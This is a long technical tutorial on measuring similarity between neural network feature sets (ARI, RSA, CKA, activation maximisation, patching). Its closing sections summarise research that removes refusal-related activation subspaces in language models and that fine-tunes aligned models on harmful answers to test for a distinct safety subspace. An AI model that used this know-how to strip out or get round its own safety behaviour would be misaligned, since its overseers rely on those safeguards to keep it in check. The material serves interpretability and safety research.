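PLSC matches directions in one feature set with directions in another. An analyst can instead compare how each set groups and spaces the inputs. If two feature sets carry the same information, they should sort the inputs into the same groups and put them at similar relative distances. This approach can also detect some nonlinear relations that PLSC misses, such as the one between *s* and *s*². If *s* takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, it sorts the inputs into four groups, and *s*² merges these into two, one for ±1 and one for ±2.

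### Clustering the inputs

The usual way to find groups is k-means clustering, which divides the inputs into a chosen number of clusters, *k*.

1. Pick *k* inputs as the starting centres.
2. Assign every input to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the inputs assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The result depends on the starting centres, so analysts run the procedure many times and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance between inputs and their centres.

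The silhouette coefficient helps to choose the number of clusters, *k*. Each input's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. An input with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Scores near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters, and the analyst keeps the *k* with the highest average score. The coefficient needs at least two clusters, so this procedure can't select *k* = 1. If the inputs form a single undivided cloud, the only sign is a low average at every *k*.

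### The Rand index and the correction for chance

After the same inputs are clustered under each of two feature sets, the Rand index measures how well the two groupings agree. Cluster labels are arbitrary, so the index compares pairs of inputs. It is the share of pairs that are in the same cluster in both groupings or in different clusters in both.

Suppose one feature set groups six items as {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the other groups them as {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}. Six items make 15 pairs. Both groupings put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both separate five other pairs, so the Rand index is 7/15, or 0.47.

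This looks like moderate agreement, but it is worse than chance. Each grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together. If we shuffled the items at random, the groupings would both join a given pair with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both separate it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected Rand index is 0.52. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (Rand index − expected value)/(1 − expected value).

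The adjusted Rand index here is (0.467 − 0.52)/0.48 = −0.11. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score 0 on average. The correction for chance matters more with more clusters, because two unrelated groupings then both separate most pairs of inputs and so agree on them. With ten equal clusters and many inputs, the unadjusted Rand index of unrelated groupings is about 0.82.

The expected value depends on how a random grouping is defined. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) derives it for three null models, which give different values for the six items.

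| Random groupings allowed | Expected Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster sizes as the originals | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| Same number of clusters, any sizes | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Any grouping of the six items | 0.62 | −0.40 |

The standard ARI's null model keeps the cluster sizes fixed, whereas k-means fixes only the number of clusters. When Gates and Ahn ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, nearly every run produced a different set of cluster sizes. The standard ARI between each run and the true digits was consistently higher than a version that allowed the sizes to vary. In 35 studies of gene activity in cancer, a different clustering method beat chance only under the standard null in seven studies and only under the alternative in three.

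They recommend a null model that holds fixed whatever the clustering method holds fixed, which for k-means is the number of clusters. For comparing two feature sets, though, there is a good case for the standard null model, which shuffles the inputs. This leaves each set's clusters intact and breaks only the correspondence between them, which is what the analyst wants to test. Either way, the report should name the null model and give the cluster sizes.

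### Low agreement without different subspaces

A low ARI often results from how the inputs were clustered. In the five-unit layer, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} have the same column space, and each puts the images at the four corners of a square. If the analyst uses four clusters for {*a*, *b*} and two for {*c*, *d*}, the larger clusters are unions of the smaller ones, but the ARI is only about 0.5 when there are many images.

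Using two clusters for both sets can be worse. Splitting the square by *s* and splitting it by *t* are equally good solutions, so the result depends on the starting centres. The ARI between these two solutions is −0.17 on the eight images in the original table, so an analyst could get this value even when comparing {*a*, *b*} with itself.

Using the silhouette coefficient to set the number of clusters would give four and prevent this mistake, but it can't help when the data have no clusters. K-means still divides a continuous cloud into *k* parts, and the boundaries are nearly arbitrary. If the inputs fill a disc evenly, every straight cut through the centre divides them equally well, and the divisions made by two cuts at right angles have an ARI of about 0 with each other.

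A useful check is to cluster the same feature set repeatedly, with new starting centres and new random samples of inputs, and compute the ARI between runs on the inputs that both samples contain. If the ARI between runs on one feature set is only 0.6, an ARI of 0.5 between two feature sets is poor evidence that they differ.

### Comparing distances directly

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares feature sets by the distances between inputs, without clustering. For each feature set, the analyst makes a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the entries above the diagonal of one table with the matching entries of the other. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters.

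Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products instead. Let *X* and *Y* be the activation matrices of the two sets, with each column's mean subtracted, and let *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. The entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*. Linear CKA is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*. The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of *X*ᵀ*Y*, so this is the same ratio that the previous section built from covariances. It runs from 0, when every unit in one set is uncorrelated with every unit in the other, to 1, when the two tables are proportional. Replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as one that falls off with distance, lets CKA detect nonlinear relations too. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*,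 fill the tables using sparse subspace clustering, which rebuilds each input from a few others.

Rotating or reflecting either set's activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, doesn't change CKA, which is why {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} scored 1 in the previous section. Rescaling a single unit changes CKA but not CCA.

The transformations RSA ignores depend on the distance measure. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances, and correlating the distance tables removes overall scale. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation. This is true when RSA uses the correlation between two inputs' activations, because correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and rotation changes that average.

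### Too few inputs and too few units

With few inputs and many units, CKA is high even for random data. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. When both sets have *P* units and there are *N* inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ *P*/(*P* + *N* + 1).

Two unrelated sets of 700 units therefore score about 0.85 with 120 inputs and about 0.07 with 10,000. This happens because every input has a large dot product with itself under both sets, so the diagonals of the tables match whether or not the sets are related. As the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs, the diagonal entries become much larger than the rest. Debiased CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts for the centring, which brings the average for unrelated data close to zero and means individual values can be negative.

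Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with human brain recordings. Uncorrected CKA rose steadily through the networks' layers whether or not they shuffled the order of the recordings, so the rise is not evidence that later layers resemble the brain more. For magnetic recordings (MEG), matched and shuffled data had equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for matched brain scans (fMRI), but showed no alignment with the MEG data.

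Debiasing for inputs leaves an error in the opposite direction when the units are themselves a sample. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that the usual correction underestimates CKA on average, by a factor of about

1/√[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/*Q*₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/*Q*₂)].

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of units sampled, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the full representations. The effective dimension is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals 300 when the variance is spread evenly over 300 dimensions. Two samples of 200 units from such a representation should have a CKA of 1, but the formula gives about 0.40. Chun and colleagues provide an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling.

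The correction is appropriate when the measured units are a sample of a larger population that the analyst wants to estimate, as when an electrode array records a small fraction of a brain region's neurons. It does not apply when pruning has selected 200 units and the analyst wants to know what information those 200 carry, because they are the whole feature set.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

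*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a remedy that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one table, as in the permutation test for PLSC, and set a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. Scores at or below τ become 0. For measures with a maximum of 1, higher scores become (score − τ)/(1 − τ). If τ is 0.86, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.29.

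The shuffled analysis has to include every selection step. Researchers often compare all the layers of one network with all the layers of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of layers even if the networks' representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network and take the highest score again. An analyst who tries several choices of *k* or several feature sets and reports the best match should also repeat that selection on the shuffled data.

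They used this method to re-examine a claim that image and language models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they instead measured similarity as the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The chance level for this measure is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, which is much lower than for CKA and doesn't depend on the number of units.

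They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. A correlation of 0.45 is lower than before but not zero, so the evidence against any shared global structure is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbourhoods. Comparing neighbours is a useful alternative to k-means because it captures local grouping without requiring the data to form clusters.

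### Benchmarks of similarity measures

No measure is best for every purpose. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on image, language and graph networks, using six tests in which the right answer was known or could be inferred from the networks' behaviour. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language networks, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. A measure based on shared neighbours ranked first for image networks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to evaluate new measures, also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

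One of the six tests is closely related to identifying separate feature sets. The researchers added artificial clues to the training data that revealed the correct label with varying reliability, so that some networks learned to rely on the clues more than others. They checked whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to networks trained with equally reliable clues than to networks whose clues differed in reliability. In their detailed examples, CKA and RSA achieved perfect scores of 1 on this test for an image network and a graph network. For BERT, a language model, CKA scored 0.38 and RSA scored 0.47, and no measure scored above 0.64. If a measure finds no difference in a language model, the measure may therefore be too weak to detect one.

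Small choices in preparing the data also matter. Two of the measures rotate one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and differ only in whether they first scale each set to the same overall size. One scored 0.49 and the other 0.86 at distinguishing BERT models by how many of their training labels were random. These tests compare whole final layers of separate networks, so the rankings may not hold for two groups of units in one layer.

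### Similar spacing with different contents

Two feature sets can agree closely without sharing a subspace. They may even be orthogonal in activation space, as {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} are. Park and colleagues attribute the moderate CKA between their two nearly orthogonal subspaces to the uneven spread of the activations, which can keep scores correlated even along perpendicular directions.

Two sets can also score as highly similar when their column spaces differ, because one dominant dimension can outweigh many weaker ones. Suppose each set contains a unit equal to 10*s*, where *s* has a variance of 1, and 20 other units with a variance of 1. The 40 weaker units are uncorrelated with *s* and with one another, so the two column spaces share only one dimension out of 21. The squared covariance of the shared unit is 100² = 10,000, and the weaker units add only 20 to each set's own total,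 so CKA is 10,000/10,020, or 0.998. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because this score is correct for what CKA measures. If *s* takes only the values 1 and −1, k-means with two clusters splits both sets by *s*, giving an ARI of 1.

Trained networks show the same effect. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA did not detect the deletion until 97 per cent of the components were gone. By then, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A weighted form of CCA detected the deletion when about 55 per cent of the components were gone and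 accuracy was 75 per cent. However, this measure was so sensitive to the random starting point that it gave the seventh layers of two equivalent networks a lower similarity score than it gave the seventh layer and any other layer compared with it in the same network.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to increase their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one data set, they reached a CKA near 1 while a classifier still recovered less about the monkey's task from the adjusted data than from the recordings. The adjusted data matched the largest principal component early on and the smaller ones only when CKA was already very high.

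A similarity score can stay high even when one set lacks a component that the other has. Suppose one set has two components, with variances of 10 and 1, and the other has only the larger one. CKA is then 10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995. Angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one set to fit the other and converts the remaining angle to a score from 0 to 1, gives 0.80. Part of this gap comes from the conversion to an angle, since converting CKA the same way gives 0.94. No fixed cut-off works for all of these measures, and Cloos and colleagues found that the score needed to recover most of the task information also varied between data sets.

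### Different spacing with the same contents

The opposite error occurs when two sets contain the same quantities in different proportions. The sets {10*s*, *t*} and {*s*, 10*t*} have identical column spaces, but their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. With two clusters, k-means splits the first set by *s* and the second by *t*, so the ARI is about 0. A low score on either measure can therefore mean that the sets weight the same quantities differently.

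Whitening each set before computing CKA separates differences in emphasis from differences in content. The whitened score is the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by √(*mn*), where *m* and *n* are the dimensions of the two column spaces. Whitening raises the score for {10*s*, *t*} and {*s*, 10*t*} from 0.02 to 1, and lowers it for the two sets that share only their dominant unit from 0.998 to 1/21, or about 0.05. Because whitening is unreliable with few inputs, the whitened score should be reported with its own shuffled baseline.

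## Finding the inputs that activate a feature set most

The numerical measures compare two feature sets but do not show what either one responds to. If two sets have an overlap score of 0.1, one might respond to fur and the other to wheels, or one to colour and the other to brightness. Activation maximisation helps to identify what they respond to by finding the inputs that produce the strongest response from a unit, a direction or a whole feature set. A person then looks at these inputs and guesses what they have in common.

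### Searching and synthesising

The simpler form of the method searches a dataset. The analyst runs many inputs through the network and looks at those that produce the highest and lowest activations, which *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) calls maximally exciting and maximally inhibiting images. The search can find only what the dataset contains, so if every dog in it stands on grass, the top images can't show whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass.

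The other form synthesises an input. Let *f*(*x*) be the activation that an image *x* produces. Starting from random noise, the analyst computes the gradient of *f*, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and repeatedly applies the update

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*/∂*x*,

where η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits this procedure to Erhan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009. It climbs to a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

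Without constraints, optimising an input usually produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes fine, meaningless patterns that activate units strongly but don't occur in real life. Researchers therefore add regularisation to steer the search towards more natural images. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image before each step so that the result can't depend on exact pixel positions. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the frequencies line up. Stronger regularisation gives more realistic images, but makes it harder to tell which parts of an image come from the network and which from the regulariser.

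Text consists of separate tokens, so an analyst can't adjust it gradually. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) swaps one token at a time. It uses gradients and the language model's own predictions to choose candidates, and keeps the swaps that raise the activation.

### What a summed activation measures

Let *h*(*x*) be the vector of a layer's activations for input *x*. The objective is *hᵢ*(*x*) for unit *i* and *v*ᵀ*h*(*x*) for a direction *v* of length one. For a subspace, let the columns of *U* be an orthonormal basis, so that *U*ᵀ*h*(*x*) gives the input's coordinates within the subspace. There is one coordinate per dimension, so the analyst has to reduce them to a single number before ranking inputs.

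The easiest way to get one number from a set of *k* units is to add up their activations, but the sum measures only one of the set's *k* dimensions. It equals √*k* times the projection of the activations onto the direction that weights every unit by 1/√*k*.

In the five-unit layer, the sum for {*c*, *d*} is (*s* + *t*) + (*s* − *t*) = 2*s*. This ranks images by *s* alone, as unit *a* does, so {*c*, *d*} and {*a*} have the same top images even though {*c*, *d*} also contains *t*. The sum for {*a*, *b*} is *s* + *t*, which is highest only when *s* and *t* are both 1. The sets {*c*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*} have the same column space, but four images tie for first place under {*c*, *d*} and only two under {*a*, *b*}.

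Equal weights also favour units whose activations vary a lot. Many networks have units that can't go below zero, and among these, the ones with large averages usually vary most. Suppose a set has two such units, *p* with an average of 10 and *q* with an average of 1. The length in the table is √(*p*² + *q*²), and centring subtracts each unit's average first.

| Image | *p* | *q* | Sum | Length | Length after centring |
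|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The sum ranks image 1 first, although that image doesn't activate *q* at all. Image 2, which activates *q* at three times *q*'s average, comes second. Centring subtracts 11 from every sum, so the order stays the same. The averages matter when an analyst compares sums between sets. If *p* and *q* belonged to different sets and each image went to the set with the larger sum, all four images would go to *p*'s set.

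A few units can dominate a real layer in this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed a vision model in which the first principal component held 96 per cent of the variance. Intervening on 50 neurons reduced that share to 4 per cent. Any sum that included those neurons would mostly reflect them.

### Better objectives for a subspace

One alternative is the length of the centred projection, ‖*U*ᵀ(*h*(*x*) − μ)‖, where μ is the list of average activations. It uses every dimension and doesn't depend on the choice of basis. Centring matters because, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it removes an offset that all inputs share. Image 3 in the table is exactly average, so its centred length is zero, but its raw length is well above that of image 4.

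The centred length still gives more weight to units that vary more. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation corrects this, and images 1, 2 and 4 then tie at 1.63. The centred length also doesn't distinguish unusually high values from unusually low ones, such as the *p* of image 1 and the *p* of image 4. Also ranking the inputs along each axis of the subspace, and looking at both ends, separates them. On the axis of *p*, images 1 and 4 are at opposite ends, and on the axis of *q*, image 2 is at the top. Principal components are a natural choice of axes, but the top images would be unstable if the components had nearly equal variances.

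*Feature Visualization* describes a similar objective for a whole layer, the sum of its squared, uncentred activations. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) also project activations onto subspaces, but they maximise relevance to the network's prediction instead of activation.

One can also search for inputs that activate several directions together. For two directions with activations *f*₁ and *f*₂, Cardoso and colleagues maximise (*f*₁^0.1 + *f*₂^0.1)^10, which favours inputs that activate both directions to a similar degree. Activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096, while activations of 8 and 0, which have the same sum, score only 8. The method produced a prompt containing the words "Stark magnet" when applied to one direction that responds to text about magnets and another that responds to Marvel films.

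Some pairs couldn't be active together because their patterns were mutually exclusive, but their directions aren't necessarily orthogonal. In Huang and Hahn's toy network, the features that never occurred together were the ones whose directions overlapped.

### Top examples depend on the dataset

An analyst can use the top inputs to guess what a feature set represents. If one set's top images show fur and another's show wheels, the analyst can then test both guesses on labelled photographs. Bavaresco and colleagues looked at top images for their VGG-19 feature sets and also computed numerical comparisons. But the guess may depend on where the inputs came from.

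Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and studied the 768 units of its final layer. The sentences that activated unit 221 most were different in each source. Those from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events with dates, and those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket or a case. Someone who looked at only one of these sources would have reached a clear but incomplete account of what activates the unit.

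To find out how common this was, annotators judged groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the groups for units, 82 per cent of the groups for random directions and 14 per cent of the groups of random sentences. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

The result for random directions is the most serious problem for feature sets. Giving every unit equal weight also produces a somewhat arbitrary direction, so a coherent group of top inputs isn't evidence that the set has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble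 one another.

Some of the apparent meaning was real. For 1.9 per cent of unit-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation in all four sources. That is a small share, but by chance even a single source would show a steady trend only 1.7 per cent of the time. The illusion may also be milder in image networks, since *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions there often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

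The same experiment illustrates why shared top inputs don't measure overlap. The 768 units are orthogonal axes, but their top-ten lists for the Quora data, with 7,680 places in total, contained only 4,551 different sentences. Random draws would have given about 7,500. One sentence appeared in the lists of 56 units, and the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places. Orthogonal directions can therefore share top inputs because some inputs are extreme in many directions. Different top inputs are also poor evidence of separation, because two strongly correlated scores can have different inputs in their top ten.

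### Predicting activations from images

If top images reveal what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across an image) and nine that weakly activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

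Ten participants were correct 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants were correct 72 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. Accuracy fell to about 65 and 73 per cent when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Showing several strongly and weakly activating images therefore helps, especially with photographs.

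*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis, unlike a dataset search, separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by covering a square of a photograph in one of two places and asking participants which version would activate the unit more. Accuracy was 68 per cent with synthetic images, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other reference images, and 60 per cent with none. Synthetic images helped a little, but the experiment found no advantage over photographs for understanding what causes a response.

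Both studies used extreme photographs as test questions, which made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every model. For two of the models, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. This matters when comparing feature sets because correlations between scores depend on the whole range of activations, not only the extremes.

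Even the original scores may have been too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the unit. Participants were still correct 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. Against these baselines instead of 50 per cent, the transformer's units were easier to interpret than the ResNet's, which reversed the earlier ranking.

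Methods for synthesising images have also improved since 2017. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test with 174 participants in which the choice of visualisation method significantly affected accuracy. *VITAL* (2025) matches synthetic images to the statistics of natural ones, and in a study with 58 participants, people found the resulting images easier to understand. The older results may therefore underestimate how much people can learn from the best current images.

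*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) supports synthesis with evidence that doesn't depend on human judgement. Researchers used image networks to predict brain activity, synthesised images to maximise the predicted response of whole brain regions, and showed some of the images to people in a scanner. The images reliably activated the targeted regions, so synthesis can find inputs that drive a large group of units in a real system. Testing whether the regions are separate would also require checking that the other regions didn't respond.

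### How networks process synthetic images

A synthetic image can activate the target unit through different intermediate steps than a photograph would. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in an unmodified Inception V1. They synthesised images for the network's class outputs and compared the activations these produced in each earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is that between photographs of the same class. The synthetic images scored about 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

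Synthesised images need caution when studying feature sets in early or middle layers, because an image synthesised for a later unit may produce patterns in those layers that photographs of the same thing don't. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

Their theoretical argument is that an analyst who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, cannot be sure of predicting even whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because many different functions share these extremes but differ everywhere else. Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it is convex, does not change this.

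This is a worst-case result, and the experiments with people suggest that typical units are more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

### Visualising learned directions

Most of these tests used single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single synthetic image may show only one of these, so the article generates several images together and adds a term to the objective that pushes them to differ. More recent work often replaces units with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.

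Colin and colleagues tested such directions in six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image, the nine photographs that activated the direction most, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the models, where 50 is chance. Others described what the direction responded to and rated their confidence. The model with the highest average confidence, DINOv2, had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions, so an analyst's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a set of images.

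The location of a direction's activation can also be misleading in a vision transformer, because each image patch receives information from all the others. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced activations back to the patches that caused them, which were often not the most active patches. One direction seemed to respond to open mouths, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches identified as causes restored the activation more effectively than inserting the most active ones.

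Cardoso and colleagues synthesised prompts for 486 directions in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Their method reached a higher activation than each of three earlier methods on 70 to 84 per cent of the directions. Three raters judged prompts for 60 directions and found this method's prompts the most interpretable. But the raters had already seen an explanation of each direction and its top dataset examples, so the ratings measure how well a prompt matches a known pattern, not whether someone could discover the pattern from the prompt alone.

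A guess about content is more useful if it predicts activations on inputs that weren't used to form it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) automates this test for images. A language model reads captions of the patches in five top images, along with their activations, and proposes a label. It then uses the label to predict the activations in five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

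Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with standard measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, including how similar the directions in its dictionary are to one another. The standard measures did not correlate with the score or with each other. Directions may therefore be nearly orthogonal but hard to name, or overlap despite having clear, different names.

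## Testing subspaces by changing activations

Recorded activations show what a layer contains, but later layers may not use much of it. If two feature sets both follow *s*, they also change together across images, so recordings can't show which set the output depends on, no matter how many images are used. An intervention can separate them by changing one set and leaving the other as it was.

### Removing and replacing a subspace

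Let *h* be a layer's activations for one input, and let the columns of *U* be an orthonormal basis for a subspace. The matrix *P* = *UU*ᵀ projects onto the subspace, so *Ph* is the part of *h* that lies inside it. Projection removal deletes this part:

*h*′ = *h* − *Ph*.

Subtracting *Ph* from the activation vector *h*, where *P* projects onto the subspace, sets every coordinate in the subspace to zero, which may be far from any normal value. If a unit's activation averages 10, setting it to zero is a large change even on inputs where its activation is typical. Subtracting *P*(*h* − μ) instead, where μ is the average activation vector, sets the coordinates to their averages.

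Subspace patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes the new value from another input:

*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*h*ₒₜₕₑᵣ − *h*).

In the five-unit layer, image 1 has activations (1, 1, 2, 0, 1) and image 7 has (−1, −1, −2, 0, 1). Patching {*a*, *b*} from image 7 into image 1 gives (−1, −1, 2, 0, 1). If the next layer again computes *y* = *a* + *b* and *z* = *c* − *d*, then *y* changes from 2 to −2 and *z* stays at 2. Patching {*c*, *d*} instead changes *z* from 2 to −2 and leaves *y* at 2.

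Patching measures and changes activations along the same directions. For a single direction *v* of length one, it measures how far the two inputs' activations differ along *v*, then moves one input's activations that far along *v*. This is a problem when a feature's probe vector differs from its representation vector. For example, if a layer has only two units, with activations *s* and *s* + *t*, and the two inputs differ in both *s* and *t*, no patch along one direction can replace *s* and preserve *t*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form of patching that can. It uses an invertible matrix to convert the activations to new coordinates, replaces some of them with the other input's values, and converts the result back with the inverse matrix. In the example, a matrix with rows (1,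 0) and (−1, 1) gives *s* and *t* as the new coordinates, so *s* can be replaced without changing *t*.

### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, changing subspace A alters behaviour 1 but not behaviour 2, and changing subspace B alters behaviour 2 but not behaviour 1. The patches on {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} above are an example. Half of this pattern is much weaker evidence. If removing A disrupts only behaviour 1, that behaviour may simply be easier to disrupt. The other half counts against this explanation, because removing B disrupts behaviour 2 but not behaviour 1.

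Zhang and Marin-Llobet found a similar crossed pattern when they removed the language and topic planes from language models. They measured only what a retrained decoder could still recover from the activations, so their result doesn't show how the removal would affect the models' output.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured how changing activations affects the behaviour of six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For their main experiment, they wrote pairs of similar prompts for five categories of refusal, including copyright, deception and sexual content. One prompt in each pair should elicit refusal and the other compliance. They used the top two principal components of the differences in activations between paired prompts as each category's subspace. They then removed one subspace at a time and measured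 how this changed the model's preference for refusing over complying in every category.

Removing a category's own subspace reliably changed the model's preference for refusing in that category, but it often changed the preference in other categories by a similar amount. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspaces for deception and policy violations affected many categories, while removing those for harmful requests and sexual content had more local effects. The overlap score can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. High overlap identified pairs that could affect each other but didn't reliably predict how strongly. Effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace was close to a "decision subspace", made up of the directions most correlated with the preference for refusing.

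Bootstrap tests showed that the subspaces were stable and far above a random-subspace baseline. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the cross-effects, but the choice of subspaces might. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions before measuring overlap but not before intervening. The subspaces they deleted probably shared these directions, which would produce cross-effects even if the categories were otherwise separate. The overlap scores were also computed for different subspaces from the ones they deleted.

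### Safety and general learning

If a model stored safe behaviour in a separate subspace, developers could protect that subspace while training the model for new tasks. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no evidence of such a subspace. They changed weights rather than activations. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and took the leading singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. As controls, they used subspaces of the same size built from random matrices or from randomly chosen singular directions.

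A subspace specific to safety should capture more of the harmful change than of the mathematical one. The candidate subspace captured about the same share of both, and no more than the random subspaces did. Changes inside it had stronger effects, but on maths as well as harmfulness, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning.

However, the effects differed in strength. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B with half of the directions kept. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

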